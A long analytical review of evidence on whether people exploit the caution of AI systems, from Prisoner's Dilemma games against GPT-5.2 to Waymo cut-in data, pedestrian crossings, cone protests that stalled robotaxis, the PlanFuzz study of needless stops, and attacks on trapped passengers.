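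Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, found no sign that people treat machines worse once they can talk to them. Their 234 participants in Britain played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Participants cooperated in 49% of rounds without any chat and in 84% after a single conversation. When they could chat with their partner before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with a human.

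GPT-5.2 mostly played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying its partner's last move. Given the payoffs, this is a strong deterrent to defection. Over five rounds, the average length of a game, a participant who always cooperates with it earns 150 points (30 a round), while one who always defects earns 105 (37 in the first round and 17 in each later one). If that game is the one chosen for payment, the defector receives £8.40 instead of £12. Without chat, an estimated 40% of participants still always defected. The study had no group in which two people played without chat, so it doesn't show whether participants would have treated a human any better.

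Labelling a partner as an AI may matter less in groups. According to *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people who see only anonymous group results respond to how the group behaves, not to the label. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that the label affected cooperation when people played one partner at a time, even though the same language model was behind every label. The study had only 30 participants, too few to say how large the effect is.

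### What drivers say they would do

Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?*, asked 998 drivers in China and South Korea about eleven kinds of aggressive driving. For example, drivers rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to pass a slow car on the right from the middle lane. Some read that the other vehicle was automated, and others read that a person was driving it. Overall, drivers reported a greater intention to bully automated vehicles. Men and younger people were more inclined to drive aggressively in general.

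*Social interactions between human and machine drivers* (Liu, 2022) reports a correlation of −0.087 between drivers' attitudes to automated vehicles and their intention to bully them, so dislike of the technology explains less than 1% of the variation in that intention. Bullying here means any improper behaviour meant to damage or obstruct another vehicle, which is broader than exploitation because it also covers cutting in out of annoyance.

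People also judge such behaviour less harshly when the victim is a machine. Liu, Zhai and Li (2022), in *Is it OK to bully automated cars?*, showed 956 people a video of a car braking hard in front of another. When the questions named the victim, people objected less if it was an automated car. This is consistent with the lack of guilt in the American games.

Not all surveys found this difference. When Liu and a colleague asked about ordinary politeness, such as not following too closely, drivers gave similar answers for automated and conventional cars. Another team, whose work Liu reviews, found greater aggression towards automated cars only among drivers whose style was already aggressive or moderate. Experientia's *Study says aggressive drivers see autonomous cars as easy prey* describes similar results from the London School of Economics, where "combative" drivers expected automated cars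 to be easier to deal with than humans. The extra risk may therefore come largely from people who already drive aggressively. All of these answers are about imagined situations, in which drivers face no consequences for bullying and no time pressure.

### How people learn the rule

Someone who has never seen a robotaxi stop for a pedestrian has little reason to step in front of one. People learn how a system behaves in several ways, and the best way depends on how bad a mistake would be for them.

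A shopper can learn a refund rule by trying it. If a chatbot pays a small claim without asking for proof, the shopper has learned most of what they need to know from one attempt, and a refusal would have wasted only a few minutes. A pedestrian can't safely learn the same way. In the earlier example, stepping out is worthwhile only if the car fails to stop less than once in 100,000 times. To be 95% sure of that from experience alone, a person would have to step out about 300,000 times without being hit. People actually judge from far less evidence, most of which comes from others.

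Some people do experiment with driverless cars on the street. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (2020) describes reactions to cars that looked driverless but had a hidden human driver, which ranged from curiosity to vandalism. The paper calls the hostile reactions "griefing", a word from online gaming for harassing other players. Someone who steps in front of a car out of curiosity learns how it responds and can use that knowledge later when in a hurry, as can anyone who was watching.

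Videos reach many more people. In *Cyclists' intentions to yield for automated cars at intersections* (2020), participants watched a positive or a negative video about automated cars and then responded to animated junctions where they had right of way. Those who had seen the negative video yielded to automated cars more often. A clip of a robotaxi stopping for a child could therefore encourage cyclists to insist on going first. A company's safety advertising could do the same, and Karpus and colleagues warn that publicity about how benevolent AI will be could make it easier for people to decide to exploit it. A video can also stay in circulation after an update has changed the car's behaviour, so viewers learn a rule that no longer holds.

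Some makers have tried to keep people from exploiting their machines' caution. Volvo announced in 2016 that it would leave its first automated cars unmarked so that other drivers wouldn't challenge them. That wouldn't work for robotaxis, which have conspicuous roof sensors, or for chatbots that identify themselves as chatbots.

Learning how a machine behaves can also make people more cooperative. In the British experiment without chat, both players cooperated in 34% of rounds during the first three games and in 52% during the last three. Participants seem to have learned that GPT-5.2 would return cooperation and punish defection. People have no such reason to cooperate more when they learn that a partner always gives way.

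### From sixty cents to streets and shops

One-shot games isolate attitudes well. The money is the same whether a person plays with a human or a machine, and nobody can retaliate later, so a difference in behaviour must come from how people regard the partner. Comparisons on the street are less clean, because a robotaxi is also safer than a human driver and has nobody at the wheel to shout at people.

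The games leave out most of what makes exploitation risky. A player who defects in Chicken may end up with no bonus, but a pedestrian who misjudges a car may die, so we can't use the 13-point gap in that game to predict how many more people will step in front of robotaxis. Larger stakes could make exploitation more or less common, since $600 is more tempting than 60 cents but taking it may feel worse. The players were also online workers who had passed a test on the rules, which nearly half of those who logged in failed. Many people in real traffic act without working out the payoffs.

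The games probably understate the problem in one respect. The American players never faced a machine that always gave way, and each played only once, so they had no policy to discover. A commuter who passes the same robotaxis every day has hundreds of chances to learn how they behave.

People's lack of guilt about exploiting machines may be a bigger problem for shops than on the streets. A company that refunds a claim before checking it is like the first player in the Trust game, where the gap between human and AI partners was 41 points. But a shop usually knows who its customer is and can refuse the next claim, while a robotaxi will rarely recognise a pedestrian who stepped out in front of it the day before.

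## How drivers and pedestrians behave around driverless cars

Players in the games kept or gave up small sums, and drivers in the surveys imagined what they would do on the road. The sensors on Waymo's cars record the actual movements of every nearby vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian. Waymo has published a large sample of these recordings, which researchers can use to test the prediction that people will take priority from a car that always yields. Researchers have studied drivers much more than pedestrians.

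### Cutting in front of a Waymo

When a driver tries to cut in front of another car, the human driving that car can speed up to close the gap or sound the horn. A Waymo does neither, so a driver who knows this might accept a smaller gap in front of one.

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which holds 104,000 clips of about nine seconds each and gives the position of every tracked road user ten times a second. The researchers kept 25,906 clips in which the Waymo was moving steadily on a highway or main road.

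They then wrote a program to find the cut-ins. To count, a moving car had to cross from a neighbouring lane, drift sideways at 0.3 metres per second or more, and enter no more than 25 metres ahead of the car behind. The manoeuvre had to last between half a second and six seconds, and the car had to finish in front, near the middle of the lane. The program found 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo and 3,172 in front of human-driven cars within 75 metres of the Waymo. Taking both groups from the same clips was a good choice because it kept the roads, the weather and much of the traffic the same.

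| | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap on entering the lane | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap, car behind at 40–65 km/h | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gaps of 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Gaps of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |
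| Median smallest distance during the manoeuvre | 12.10 m | 13.21 m |

The gap is measured from the rear bumper of the car cutting in to the front bumper of the car behind, at the moment the first car enters the lane. Drivers left a median of two metres less in front of the Waymo. A difference that large would occur by chance less than once in ten million times, but it is small compared with the ordinary variation between drivers. If you picked one cut-in of each kind at random, the Waymo's gap would be smaller about 57% of the time.

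Cut-ins in front of the Waymo happened at higher speeds, which could have distorted the comparison. Alhuraish and colleagues therefore repeated it using only cases where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, which left 291 and 1,007 cut-ins. The difference in gap shrank only slightly, to 1.74 metres. At 50 km/h, the Waymo would cover its gap in a little over half a second, and a human driver in about two thirds of a second.

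The smallest gaps don't fit the same pattern. Drivers left less than five metres in 14.4% of cut-ins in front of human drivers but only 9.1% of those in front of the Waymo. Someone exploiting the Waymo's caution would presumably use these gaps most, since human drivers are likely to object to them most strongly. The researchers suggest that the Waymo's reliable braking keeps such gaps from lasting. But they measured each gap at the moment of entry, so this explanation works only if the Waymo starts to brake before the other car has crossed into its lane.

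### Problems with the measurements

Alhuraish and colleagues treat the larger speed advantage as evidence of exploitation, because drivers seem to approach the Waymo at a higher "closing speed". That is a mistake if the car cutting in is already ahead, because its extra speed then carries it away from the Waymo. With a speed advantage of 6.9 km/h, the gap grows by 1.9 metres every second, enough to make up almost all of the difference from the gap left for human-driven cars in the first second.

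The paper gives the median car cutting in as 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo, but one passage puts the Waymo at least as fast as the other car in 91.4% of cases. Both can't be true, and the figures make sense only if that comparison is reversed, with the Waymo catching up in just 61 of the 706 cases. Even in those 61, the median time to a collision was about ten seconds, assuming neither car changed speed. The paper's "representative" example is one of these unusual cases. The driver enters 7.6 metres ahead and then brakes, which brings the Waymo within 1.1 seconds of hitting the car. That would alarm a passenger, but most of the 706 cut-ins were probably drivers overtaking a slower car and moving back over.

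The figures for the smallest distance during the manoeuvre are also a problem. This distance can't be greater than the distance at entry, yet its median in front of the Waymo is 12.10 metres, while the median gap at entry is 7.58 metres. The figures for human-driven cars have the same problem. The excess is roughly a car's length in both groups, so perhaps one measure runs between the centres of the cars and the other between their bumpers, but the paper doesn't explain it. Measured by the smallest distance, the Waymo's disadvantage is 1.1 metres, not two.

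The median lane change took only 0.6 seconds, just above the program's half-second minimum, while the example in the paper took 2.5 seconds. The program may be timing only the end of each manoeuvre. It may also be counting some cars that drifted without leaving their lane.

Even with perfect measurements, the Waymo's own driving could produce the result. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier work showing that automated cars leave much more time between themselves and the car ahead than people do. A driver who overtakes a Waymo therefore often has open road in front of it to move into. The driver can keep up speed and move over as soon as the Waymo's front bumper is clear, whereas in a line of human drivers the same person has to match the speed of the line and squeeze in. This would explain the higher speeds, the shorter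 typical gap and the rarity of very tight gaps, even if drivers gave no thought to how the Waymo would react. Alhuraish and colleagues concede that they can't separate this effect from the driver's intentions.

A better comparison would match cut-ins by the total space between the car behind and the car ahead. It would also count the gaps that drivers rejected, because gap acceptance means the smallest space a driver is willing to enter, and the study includes only the spaces that drivers entered.

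The counts also don't show whether drivers cut in on Waymos more often than on human-driven cars. The human-driven cars had more cut-ins in total, but that is expected because each clip has one Waymo and often many other cars. Researchers first described the dataset in 2021. Waymo's cars have since become more assertive, as Bindley (2025) reports in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, so drivers may treat them differently now.

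### Changing only the label

In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (2022), Soni, Reddy and colleagues kept a car's driving constant and changed only what people believed about it. On a quiet road in the Netherlands, a professional driver drove a Toyota Prius with and without a fake laser scanner on its roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on its side. When the car was disguised, he kept his hands low on the wheel so that it would seem to drive itself.

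Eighteen men, driving their own cars, each met the Prius ten times, and it was disguised in six of those meetings. They first waited in a car park as it approached at 40 km/h, and lowered a hand to mark the last moment at which they would still have pulled out in front of it. They then followed it for about a kilometre and overtook when it slowed down.

The men were willing to pull out later in front of the disguised Prius, and after overtaking it they moved back in closer to its front bumper. They didn't follow it more closely overall, as half of them kept a longer distance behind the "self-driving" car and half a shorter one. Alhuraish and colleagues incorrectly cite this experiment as having found shorter following distances too.

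Soni and colleagues explain the pattern by who has to keep a safe distance. When you pull out in front of a car, its driver has to avoid hitting you, so your trust in that driver matters, whereas when you follow a car, you have to keep the distance yourself. A driverless car's caution would therefore affect behaviour mainly in front of it, where other road users can also force it to yield.

Before the last three disguised runs, nine of the men read that the car drove very safely and could predict what others would do. Eight others read that it sometimes failed to detect its surroundings. The smallest gap the first group would accept fell from 8.8 seconds to 7.6, a reduction of about 14 metres at that speed. The second group's hardly changed, perhaps because the men could see a person in the car who could take over. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first group started with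 much larger gaps and so had more room to reduce them, everyone had had more practice by then, and the two groups did not differ significantly afterwards.

Men who trusted the car more tended to accept smaller gaps, although the correlations were modest, at about −0.35. Among the less aggressive drivers, trust was similarly related to the gaps they accepted from the undisguised Prius. On average, though, the men reported trusting the two versions equally, so a difference in reported trust can't explain why they pulled out later in front of the disguised one. They may have expected less trouble from a computer if they misjudged the gap, but the researchers did not ask about that.

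The men took no risk by making a hand gesture instead of pulling out. They also knew which car was supposed to be which, because the researchers had shown them photographs. Twelve of the 18 had a master's degree or a doctorate. The experiment shows that a label can change what drivers say they would accept, even when the car drives the same way. It doesn't show how large the effect would be for a driver who really had to pull out.

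Being in a hurry may strengthen the effect. Soni and colleagues describe a German simulator experiment by Trende and others, in which 17 drivers under time pressure were more likely to accept a gap at a junction when the approaching car was automated.

### Following a driverless car

Following behaviour is a useful check on whether people are exploiting the caution of automated cars, because a driver behind a cautious car gains little from that caution. Following closely won't make the car move over sooner. If people still drive closer to automated cars, they probably do so because they feel safer there.

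Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior*, had ten drivers in China follow an automated car and a human-driven one at speeds up to 60 km/h. When drivers could recognise the automated car, some, whom the researchers call believers, followed it more closely, sceptics hung back, and the rest drove as usual. When the cars looked the same, drivers followed both the same way. Zhao and colleagues conclude that people were responding to their trust in the technology and not to how the car drove.

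By contrast, an experiment in Texas found that people drove differently and felt more comfortable behind an automated car (Rahmati, Khajeh Hosseini and colleagues, 2019, *Influence of Autonomous Vehicles on Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers*). Each of the nine participants drove the last of three cars on a test track. The middle car either copied the speeds of a real driver on a freeway or followed a formula for automated driving, which made its speed changes smoother. Participants did not know which kind of car they were following, according to *Characterizing Human–Automated Vehicle Interactions* (Zhang and Talebpour, 2024), which reanalysed the data.

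People can't exploit a policy they don't know they are facing, so those nine drivers must have been reacting to the smoother driving. The ten drivers in China didn't react to the driving alone, perhaps because their automated car drove more like a person. Both experiments were so small that the disagreement could also be due to chance.

Recordings of real traffic cover many more drivers than controlled experiments do, but give researchers less control. Wen and colleagues used Waymo's data in 2022 and found that drivers leave a shorter time gap behind a Waymo than behind a human-driven car. Rahmani and colleagues describe several studies of such recordings with the same result. In some of them, people behind automated cars also drove more steadily and had more time before they would have hit the car ahead at their current speeds, which doesn't look like risk-taking.

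*Beyond behavioural change* tests three reasons why people might follow automated cars more closely than human-driven ones even if they treat both the same way. The two kinds of car may have been recorded in different traffic conditions. Automated cars may vary their speed less, and people can follow a steady car more closely whether or not a person is driving it. Automated cars may also have a different general driving style. Using data from Lyft's test cars, the paper finds that all three contributed to the shorter following distances. So part of what looks like confidence in automated cars comes from the traffic they drive in and the way they drive.

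Drivers who adapt to automated cars don't all adapt in the same way. In *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, more than 90% of participants changed how they drove in a simulator, but the changes varied so much that the researchers could not say how large the overall effect was. An average effect close to zero could hide some drivers who take advantage of automated cars and others who give them extra room.

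### Exploitation or an accurate reading of risk

Alhuraish and colleagues suggest two reasons why drivers accept smaller gaps in front of Waymos, and say both may apply. Some drivers may know that a Waymo won't try to block them, and deliberately take gaps they would not take in front of a human driver. Others may have learned from experience, without thinking about it, that the car brakes smoothly and reliably, and so feel safe with less room.

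The second group could well be right. At 45 km/h, a car that starts braking 0.16 seconds sooner needs two metres less to stop. If a Waymo reacts that much faster than a typical human driver, a gap of 7.6 metres in front of it is as safe as 9.6 metres in front of a person. That is uncertain, though, because one of the studies Rahmani and colleagues review found that automated cars took longer than people to respond to various events in traffic.

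The cut-in data fit this second explanation better than deliberate pushing. Drivers took very tight gaps less often in front of the Waymo than in front of human-driven cars, and most were moving away from it as they entered. They also caused little delay. The Waymo slowed by a median of 2.4 km/h over the next two seconds, compared with 1.4 km/h for a human-driven car, a difference a passenger would hardly notice. Some of the 706 drivers may still have cut in because they knew the car would let them, but position data can't show their motives, and nobody asked them.

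What a company should do depends on why drivers cut in. A Waymo that sometimes closed the gap would discourage drivers who are taking advantage of it, but if they are only correctly predicting that it will brake, closing the gap would add danger without correcting anything. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars keep at least two more metres of room when there is traffic in the next lane. This would protect passengers in either case, but it would also give other drivers more space to cut in.

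Junctions with a stop sign on every side are closer to the game of chicken, because no approach has standing priority. Rahmani and colleagues studied recordings from Waymo and Lyft at such junctions. The automated cars kept larger safety margins than people did, which sometimes surprised human drivers and could create danger. People behaved more consistently towards automated cars than towards each other. This is to be expected if drivers know what the automated car will do, but the finding is not enough to establish whether they used that knowledge to go first or only to avoid confusion. The results also differed between Waymo and Lyft, so findings about one company's cars may not apply to another's.

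### When people think nobody is driving

Some people deliberately interfere with driverless cars. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* describes this "griefing" during several field studies of a car with a hidden driver. Companies had mentioned such incidents before, but the researchers believed theirs was the first public video of them.

The researchers describe selected examples and give no rate, so their work shows that people do this but not how often. Not all the examples are exploitation. Someone who teases a car to see what it does may just be curious, and vandalism doesn't depend on the car's caution.

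The same goes for the best-known early American incidents. Stern's *Top 12 Ways People Could Prank a Fully Driverless Vehicle* reports that police in Chandler, Arizona, recorded more than 20 attacks on Waymo's test cars. People threw rocks, punctured a tyre and swerved towards the cars, and in one case someone pointed a gun. Throwing rocks at a car doesn't take advantage of its caution. Swerving at it comes closer to exploitation, since the driver may be relying on the car to get out of the way, but a driver angry at the company might do it too.

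Video of real robotaxis avoids the problem of the hidden driver, who can only imitate the software's responses. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) describes a study by Brown and colleagues of how other drivers reacted to a real automated car in publicly available recordings. Scarì and colleagues value the study's realism but note that examining individual encounters doesn't allow a systematic evaluation. People are also more likely to post a clip of a robotaxi stuck behind a line of pushy drivers than one of an uneventful junction, so counting clips would exaggerate how often robotaxis get stuck.

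### Pedestrians

There is little direct evidence about pedestrians, although Millard-Ball's prediction centres on them. Scarì and colleagues call pedestrian crossing perhaps the most studied situation involving people and automated vehicles, but most of these experiments use a car whose movements were recorded in advance. Participants can't make such a car stop by stepping out, so they can't learn that this works.

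Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler filmed Waymo robotaxis passing him at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. Slashdot quotes him as saying that he tried to cross in front of them more than 20 times and that they stopped about three times in ten. He couldn't work out what made them stop, since crossing with another person, putting one foot out, and choosing heavy or light traffic all worked only sometimes. Waymos also failed to yield when he was stuck on a small median halfway across, according to Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk*.

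Darting into the street was the one thing he found that worked. A person in a hurry who ran the same experiment would have learned that waiting politely fails seven times in ten and that rushing out stops the car. Pedestrians learn the same lesson from cautious cars in Millard-Ball's argument, but here the car is cautious only toward people who have already taken the risk. The speed limit on that road is 35 mph (56 km/h), so a pedestrian who relies on this lesson and is wrong once could be killed.

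Six stops in 20 attempts is a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 12% and 54%. Fowler tested only one crossing, and friends told him that Waymos were too careful on quiet streets and too aggressive around schools. He acknowledged that many human drivers don't stop either, but he did not measure how many, so his test doesn't show whether a Waymo is easier or harder to stop than a human driver. Waymo conceded an "opportunity for continued improvement" in how its cars deal with pedestrians.

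Phil Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the cars should have stopped. He suggested that they make a point of stopping for anyone standing on a marked crosswalk, which might encourage human drivers to do the same. Pedestrians would then learn that they could rely on the cars to stop and didn't need to run in front of them. They would also learn that they could delay the cars whenever they liked, though pedestrians usually have priority at a marked crosswalk.

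Fowler's test measured what the cars do. To measure exploitation, researchers would have to compare how pedestrians respond to approaching Waymos and to approaching human drivers at the same crossing, speed and distance. If 2% of people stepped out in front of human drivers and 3% in front of Waymos, researchers would need about 3,800 encounters with each kind of car to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The dataset behind the cut-in study tracks pedestrians as well as cars, so some of the data needed is already public.

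The Chinese evidence on pedestrians is even weaker. Zhao's ten participants were drivers following another car, and the Chinese respondents to the bullying survey were also drivers, so neither study shows how pedestrians behave around Apollo Go's robotaxis. Results from San Francisco would be a poor guide, because road-crossing customs differ so much between places.

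## Stopping driverless cars on purpose

A driver who cuts in front of a Waymo slows it by a couple of kilometres an hour, but other people want to stop the car completely. Protesters in San Francisco have stopped robotaxis with traffic cones, men have stopped them to get a passenger's phone number, and a man in Denver has been stopping them this autumn to throw eggs. They all rely on a driverless car halting and waiting when it meets something it can't resolve.

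### What happens when a car gets stuck

The details differ between companies, but the sequence usually goes like this:

1. The car's software detects an object and predicts what it will do next.
2. If the software finds no safe way past, the car stops. Nothing has failed yet. The car is waiting, as it would at a red light, and it will drive on when the way clears.
3. If the way doesn't clear, or the software isn't confident about what it has detected, the car sends a question to a remote assistant.
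4. If the trip still can't continue, the car stays stopped in a minimal risk condition.
5. The company sends someone to clear the obstruction or drive the car away.

According to the California Senate Committee on Transportation's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), remote assistants answer prompts from the car, for example by helping it find a route around an obstacle, while the car keeps driving itself. State regulations, set out in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, distinguish them from remote drivers, who brake and steer from a distance in real time. Waymo says it has no remote drivers.

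The same regulations define a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that a car reaches "in order to reduce the risk of a crash". The definition is meant for system failures and for cars that have left the conditions they were designed for. Stopping usually works well in both cases, because a burst tyre or a dead sensor causes no further trouble once the car is stationary, and waiting gives help time to arrive.

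None of this holds for a person who wants the car stopped. They succeed as soon as it stops, and they also control when it can leave. Someone who stands at the bumper keeps the car at the second step for as long as they stay there. A cone on the bonnet can take it to the fifth step, because a remote assistant can't lift the cone off.

Recovery also depends on a small staff. Waymo told a US Senate hearing that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time, for a fleet that then numbered roughly 3,000. That seems to be enough on an ordinary day. Waymo's California filings for the third quarter of 2026 list 161,824 assisted stops, or about 73 an hour. That would be about one per assistant per hour if staffing hadn't changed and the rest of the country needed no help.

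Driverless cars cause trouble when many of them stop at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out the traffic lights and more than a thousand Waymos stopped, at least 14 for every remote assistant. According to Fortune (2025), people thought the stranded cars might block firefighters and police on emergency calls.

### The cone campaign of July 2023

Safe Street Rebel is an anonymous San Francisco group that campaigns against cars and for walking, cycling and public transport. The California Public Utilities Commission planned to vote on 13 July 2023 on whether to let Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, carry paying passengers all over the city at any hour. The group called the days before the vote the "Week of Cone". *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis with one simple trick* (Taylor, 2023) describes a video in which the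 group told viewers to find a traffic cone, make sure the car was empty, and place the cone gently on the bonnet.

A reporter from Mission Local (2023) went out with four members, all on bicycles, on the night of 8 July. They stopped a Waymo and a Cruise car in the middle of Steiner Street, stopped a second Cruise at 10:40 pm, and gave up at 11. On their best night that week they had stopped about ten cars, though they sometimes noticed they had coned the same Cruise twice. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023) reports that a coned car's side lights began to flash orange and the car stayed where it was until someone came to remove the cone.

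It isn't clear why the cones stopped the cars. Mission Local says the software treats cones as a sign of an emergency. Waymo called the group's understanding of its cars "incorrect" but didn't offer another explanation, and neither company answered NPR's questions about it.

Nobody published a log of how long the cars were stopped, but the activists said from experience that a crew could arrive within ten minutes. At that rate, the companies lost about 100 minutes of driving even on the activists' best night. Cruise was running 300 cars at night and Waymo about 100, so that equals stopping both fleets for 15 seconds. This estimate supports Cruise's statement to Taylor that the campaign had little impact on its fleet.

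The group did get publicity. One of its tweets drew 4.6 million views, and some 35 news organisations asked for interviews. An organiser told NPR that the group wanted "a funny image that could captivate people", and it found one in a traffic cone stopping a car backed by billions of dollars.

### Whether the activists had a point

The activists' main complaint was that the cars block buses and emergency vehicles, and people outside the protest were making the same complaint. Jeanine Nicholson, the chief of the city's fire department, said her staff had logged 66 incidents since May 2022, including cars that ran over hoses, drove into active fire scenes and blocked fire engines. The police and fire departments later counted 55 cases in six months in which a driverless car got in the way of a rescue operation, according to KQED. That is about nine a month, compared with about five a month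 in Nicholson's count. The two counts may not cover the same things, and the fleets were growing, but Nicholson also said that the problems were becoming more frequent.

Public transport had fewer recorded problems. Taylor cites 12 incidents between September 2022 and March 2023, including a robotaxi that blocked a bus in a narrow street and another that stopped just in front of a light-rail train. The true number could be much higher.

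The group also objected to companies using the city as a testing ground. Manissa Maharawal, who has studied San Francisco's protests against the technology industry, told NPR that residents get very little say when companies try out products there. Making the cars drive better wouldn't address that complaint.

One objection to coning is that it causes more of the stalls the activists were complaining about. San Francisco's transport agency, which had also complained about stalled robotaxis, said it did not endorse anything that might increase their number. The activists did try to limit the harm. They avoided bus stops and cars in the middle of an intersection, and they tried to leave cars with passengers alone. Once they failed to see a woman through a Waymo's dark windows, and she swore at them. After that they agreed to call out "clear" before placing a cone. These rules were fairly careful,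 but coning still left cars standing in the road, and the activists also used the video to invite strangers to join in, who might be less careful.

Several cyclists who commented on Mission Local's story thought the group had picked the wrong target, because driverless cars stop for bicycles more reliably than human drivers do. That is a good argument about road safety, but it doesn't address the problem of robotaxis blocking fire engines.

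Waymo called the coning vandalism and said it would notify the police, and Cruise said it risked creating congestion. The commission voted in August, about a month later than planned, and decided by 3 to 1 to let both companies pick up passengers at all hours. The same month, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, California's Department of Motor Vehicles made the company halve its fleet. The department suspended Cruise's permits in October, after one of the company's cars struck a pedestrian and then stopped on top of them. It took both actions because of the collisions, not the coning. The October case also shows that stopping can be the wrong thing to do even when nobody is trying to exploit it.

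### Stops that nothing on the road requires

Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, looked for flaws that make driverless cars stop for harmless objects beside the road, even when their lane is clear. Their tool, PlanFuzz, tests the planning software, which decides whether the car carries on, stops or changes lanes. It uses fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of varied inputs until one makes it misbehave.

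PlanFuzz uses rules based on ordinary driving norms to tell needless stops from sensible ones. Each rule lists conditions for the objects around the car, such as staying off the road, under which the car should keep to its plan. PlanFuzz generates objects that meet these conditions and measures how close the driving software comes to abandoning its plan. It then varies the arrangements that brought the software closest and repeats the process until the software abandons its plan or time runs out.

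The team used PlanFuzz to test three planning programs from Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, starting from 11,912 simulated traffic situations. They found nine flaws, with at least one in each program. Seven could make a car stop permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination by blocking a necessary manoeuvre, and one could cause an emergency stop. When the researchers reran the tests from the situations that had exposed the flaws, PlanFuzz found each flaw again in 46 seconds on average, while a general-purpose fuzzer found none in 24 hours.

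They then tested three of the flaws on complete driving systems in a simulator. In one run, the car was still standing on a clear road after half an hour, and they confirmed from the code that it would never have moved. To check that this wasn't a quirk of the simulation, they drove a real car by hand past similar objects in a car park and fed the sensor recordings to the software, which output a decision to stop in every frame.

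Only one of the nine flaws looked like a programming mistake that a patch could fix, and the other eight came from caution. Some of the software kept too wide a margin around stationary objects, and some assumed too readily that a pedestrian, a parked bicycle or a car behind was about to get in the way. Wan and colleagues warn that simply narrowing the margins could make the car less safe. They suggest shrinking the margins at low speed, when a car needs less room, and having the software recognise suspicious arrangements of objects, but they didn't build or test either idea.

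These eight flaws are hard to remove for the same reason that designers choose caution. If braking is worthwhile whenever the chance of hitting a person is above one in a million, a pedestrian standing on the pavement may be reason enough to wait. The software has to take into account how long the car has already waited, and how unlikely it is that someone who hasn't moved for ten minutes is about to step out.

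The researchers could examine only open-source code, so the study doesn't show that Waymo's software has similar flaws. They describe a video of a Waymo that got stuck for more than ten minutes near cones that weren't blocking its way. The screen inside the car showed that it had detected everything correctly, which made them suspect the planning software. The car asked for remote help twice, but the help made things worse, and a crew had to come out.

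### Passengers in a car that won't move

The cone campaigners wanted to stop empty cars, but others could stop an occupied car to frighten or rob the passenger.

Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* describes several cases from San Francisco in 2024. A man knocked on the window of a Waymo at a traffic light, pulled out a knife, waved it around and walked off. Graffiti taggers drew on another car while a man and his dog sat inside. KQED covered a third case, in which two men stood in front of a woman's Waymo and demanded her phone number. At the time, Gazetteer SF had found no report of anyone violently assaulting or robbing a robotaxi passenger.

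In January 2026, a man attacked a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other passengers in San Francisco. According to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), he crossed in front of the car, turned back and began to scream at them. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. The passengers called the police and Waymo's support line. Waymo told them that it would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that they would be all right with the doors locked. They couldn't take the wheel because the software doesn't allow it, and getting out seemed more dangerous than staying.

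The incident lasted about six minutes. Bystanders began to cheer the man on, which distracted him, and he wandered far enough from the car for it to drive away. The police arrived shortly afterwards, and their report supports Fulop's account. The car behaved as its makers intended throughout, leaving as soon as the space around it was clear.

*Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) summarises a worse case, which the San Francisco Chronicle published in July. Sherman Watson was in the front passenger seat of a Waymo late one night in May when two men attacked the car and shattered the windscreen. He was stuck there for about ten minutes, unable to sound the horn or get customer service to move the car. The car had stayed put after one of the men grabbed its bumper, according to *Incident 1599* (AI Incident Database, 2026). Watson reported a possible cut from the glass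 and later sought therapy. Waymo has refused to give him the car's video of the attack.

Waymo called the January attack a "rare occurrence", and it is probably right. The company provided 15 million trips in 2025, so even 15 such attacks in a year would be one per million trips. But nobody outside Waymo can count them, because outsiders only know of cases where the victim posted a video or spoke to a journalist.

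### Whether the car should drive off

A taxi driver in the same situation would have driven off within seconds, and most people wouldn't blame the driver. Fulop says passengers deserve better than a policy that leaves them trapped, and that he would avoid Waymo at night unless the company changed it.

A driverless car that tries to escape an attacker could hit someone, and SFist asks whether the software should try to get away even if that meant hitting the attacker or a pedestrian. To escape safely, the software would have to distinguish a man trying to break in from a drunk leaning on the bonnet or someone waving the car down for help, and all three can look much the same to a sensor. In the January incident, there was also a crowd nearby.

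A human could make that judgement instead, but Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon safety researcher, told Gazetteer SF that someone in a call centre would probably take longer to work out what was going on than the passenger could safely wait. He thought a small team of crisis specialists with full control of the car might do better. California's regulations would already class these specialists as remote drivers, but Waymo would have to start employing some.

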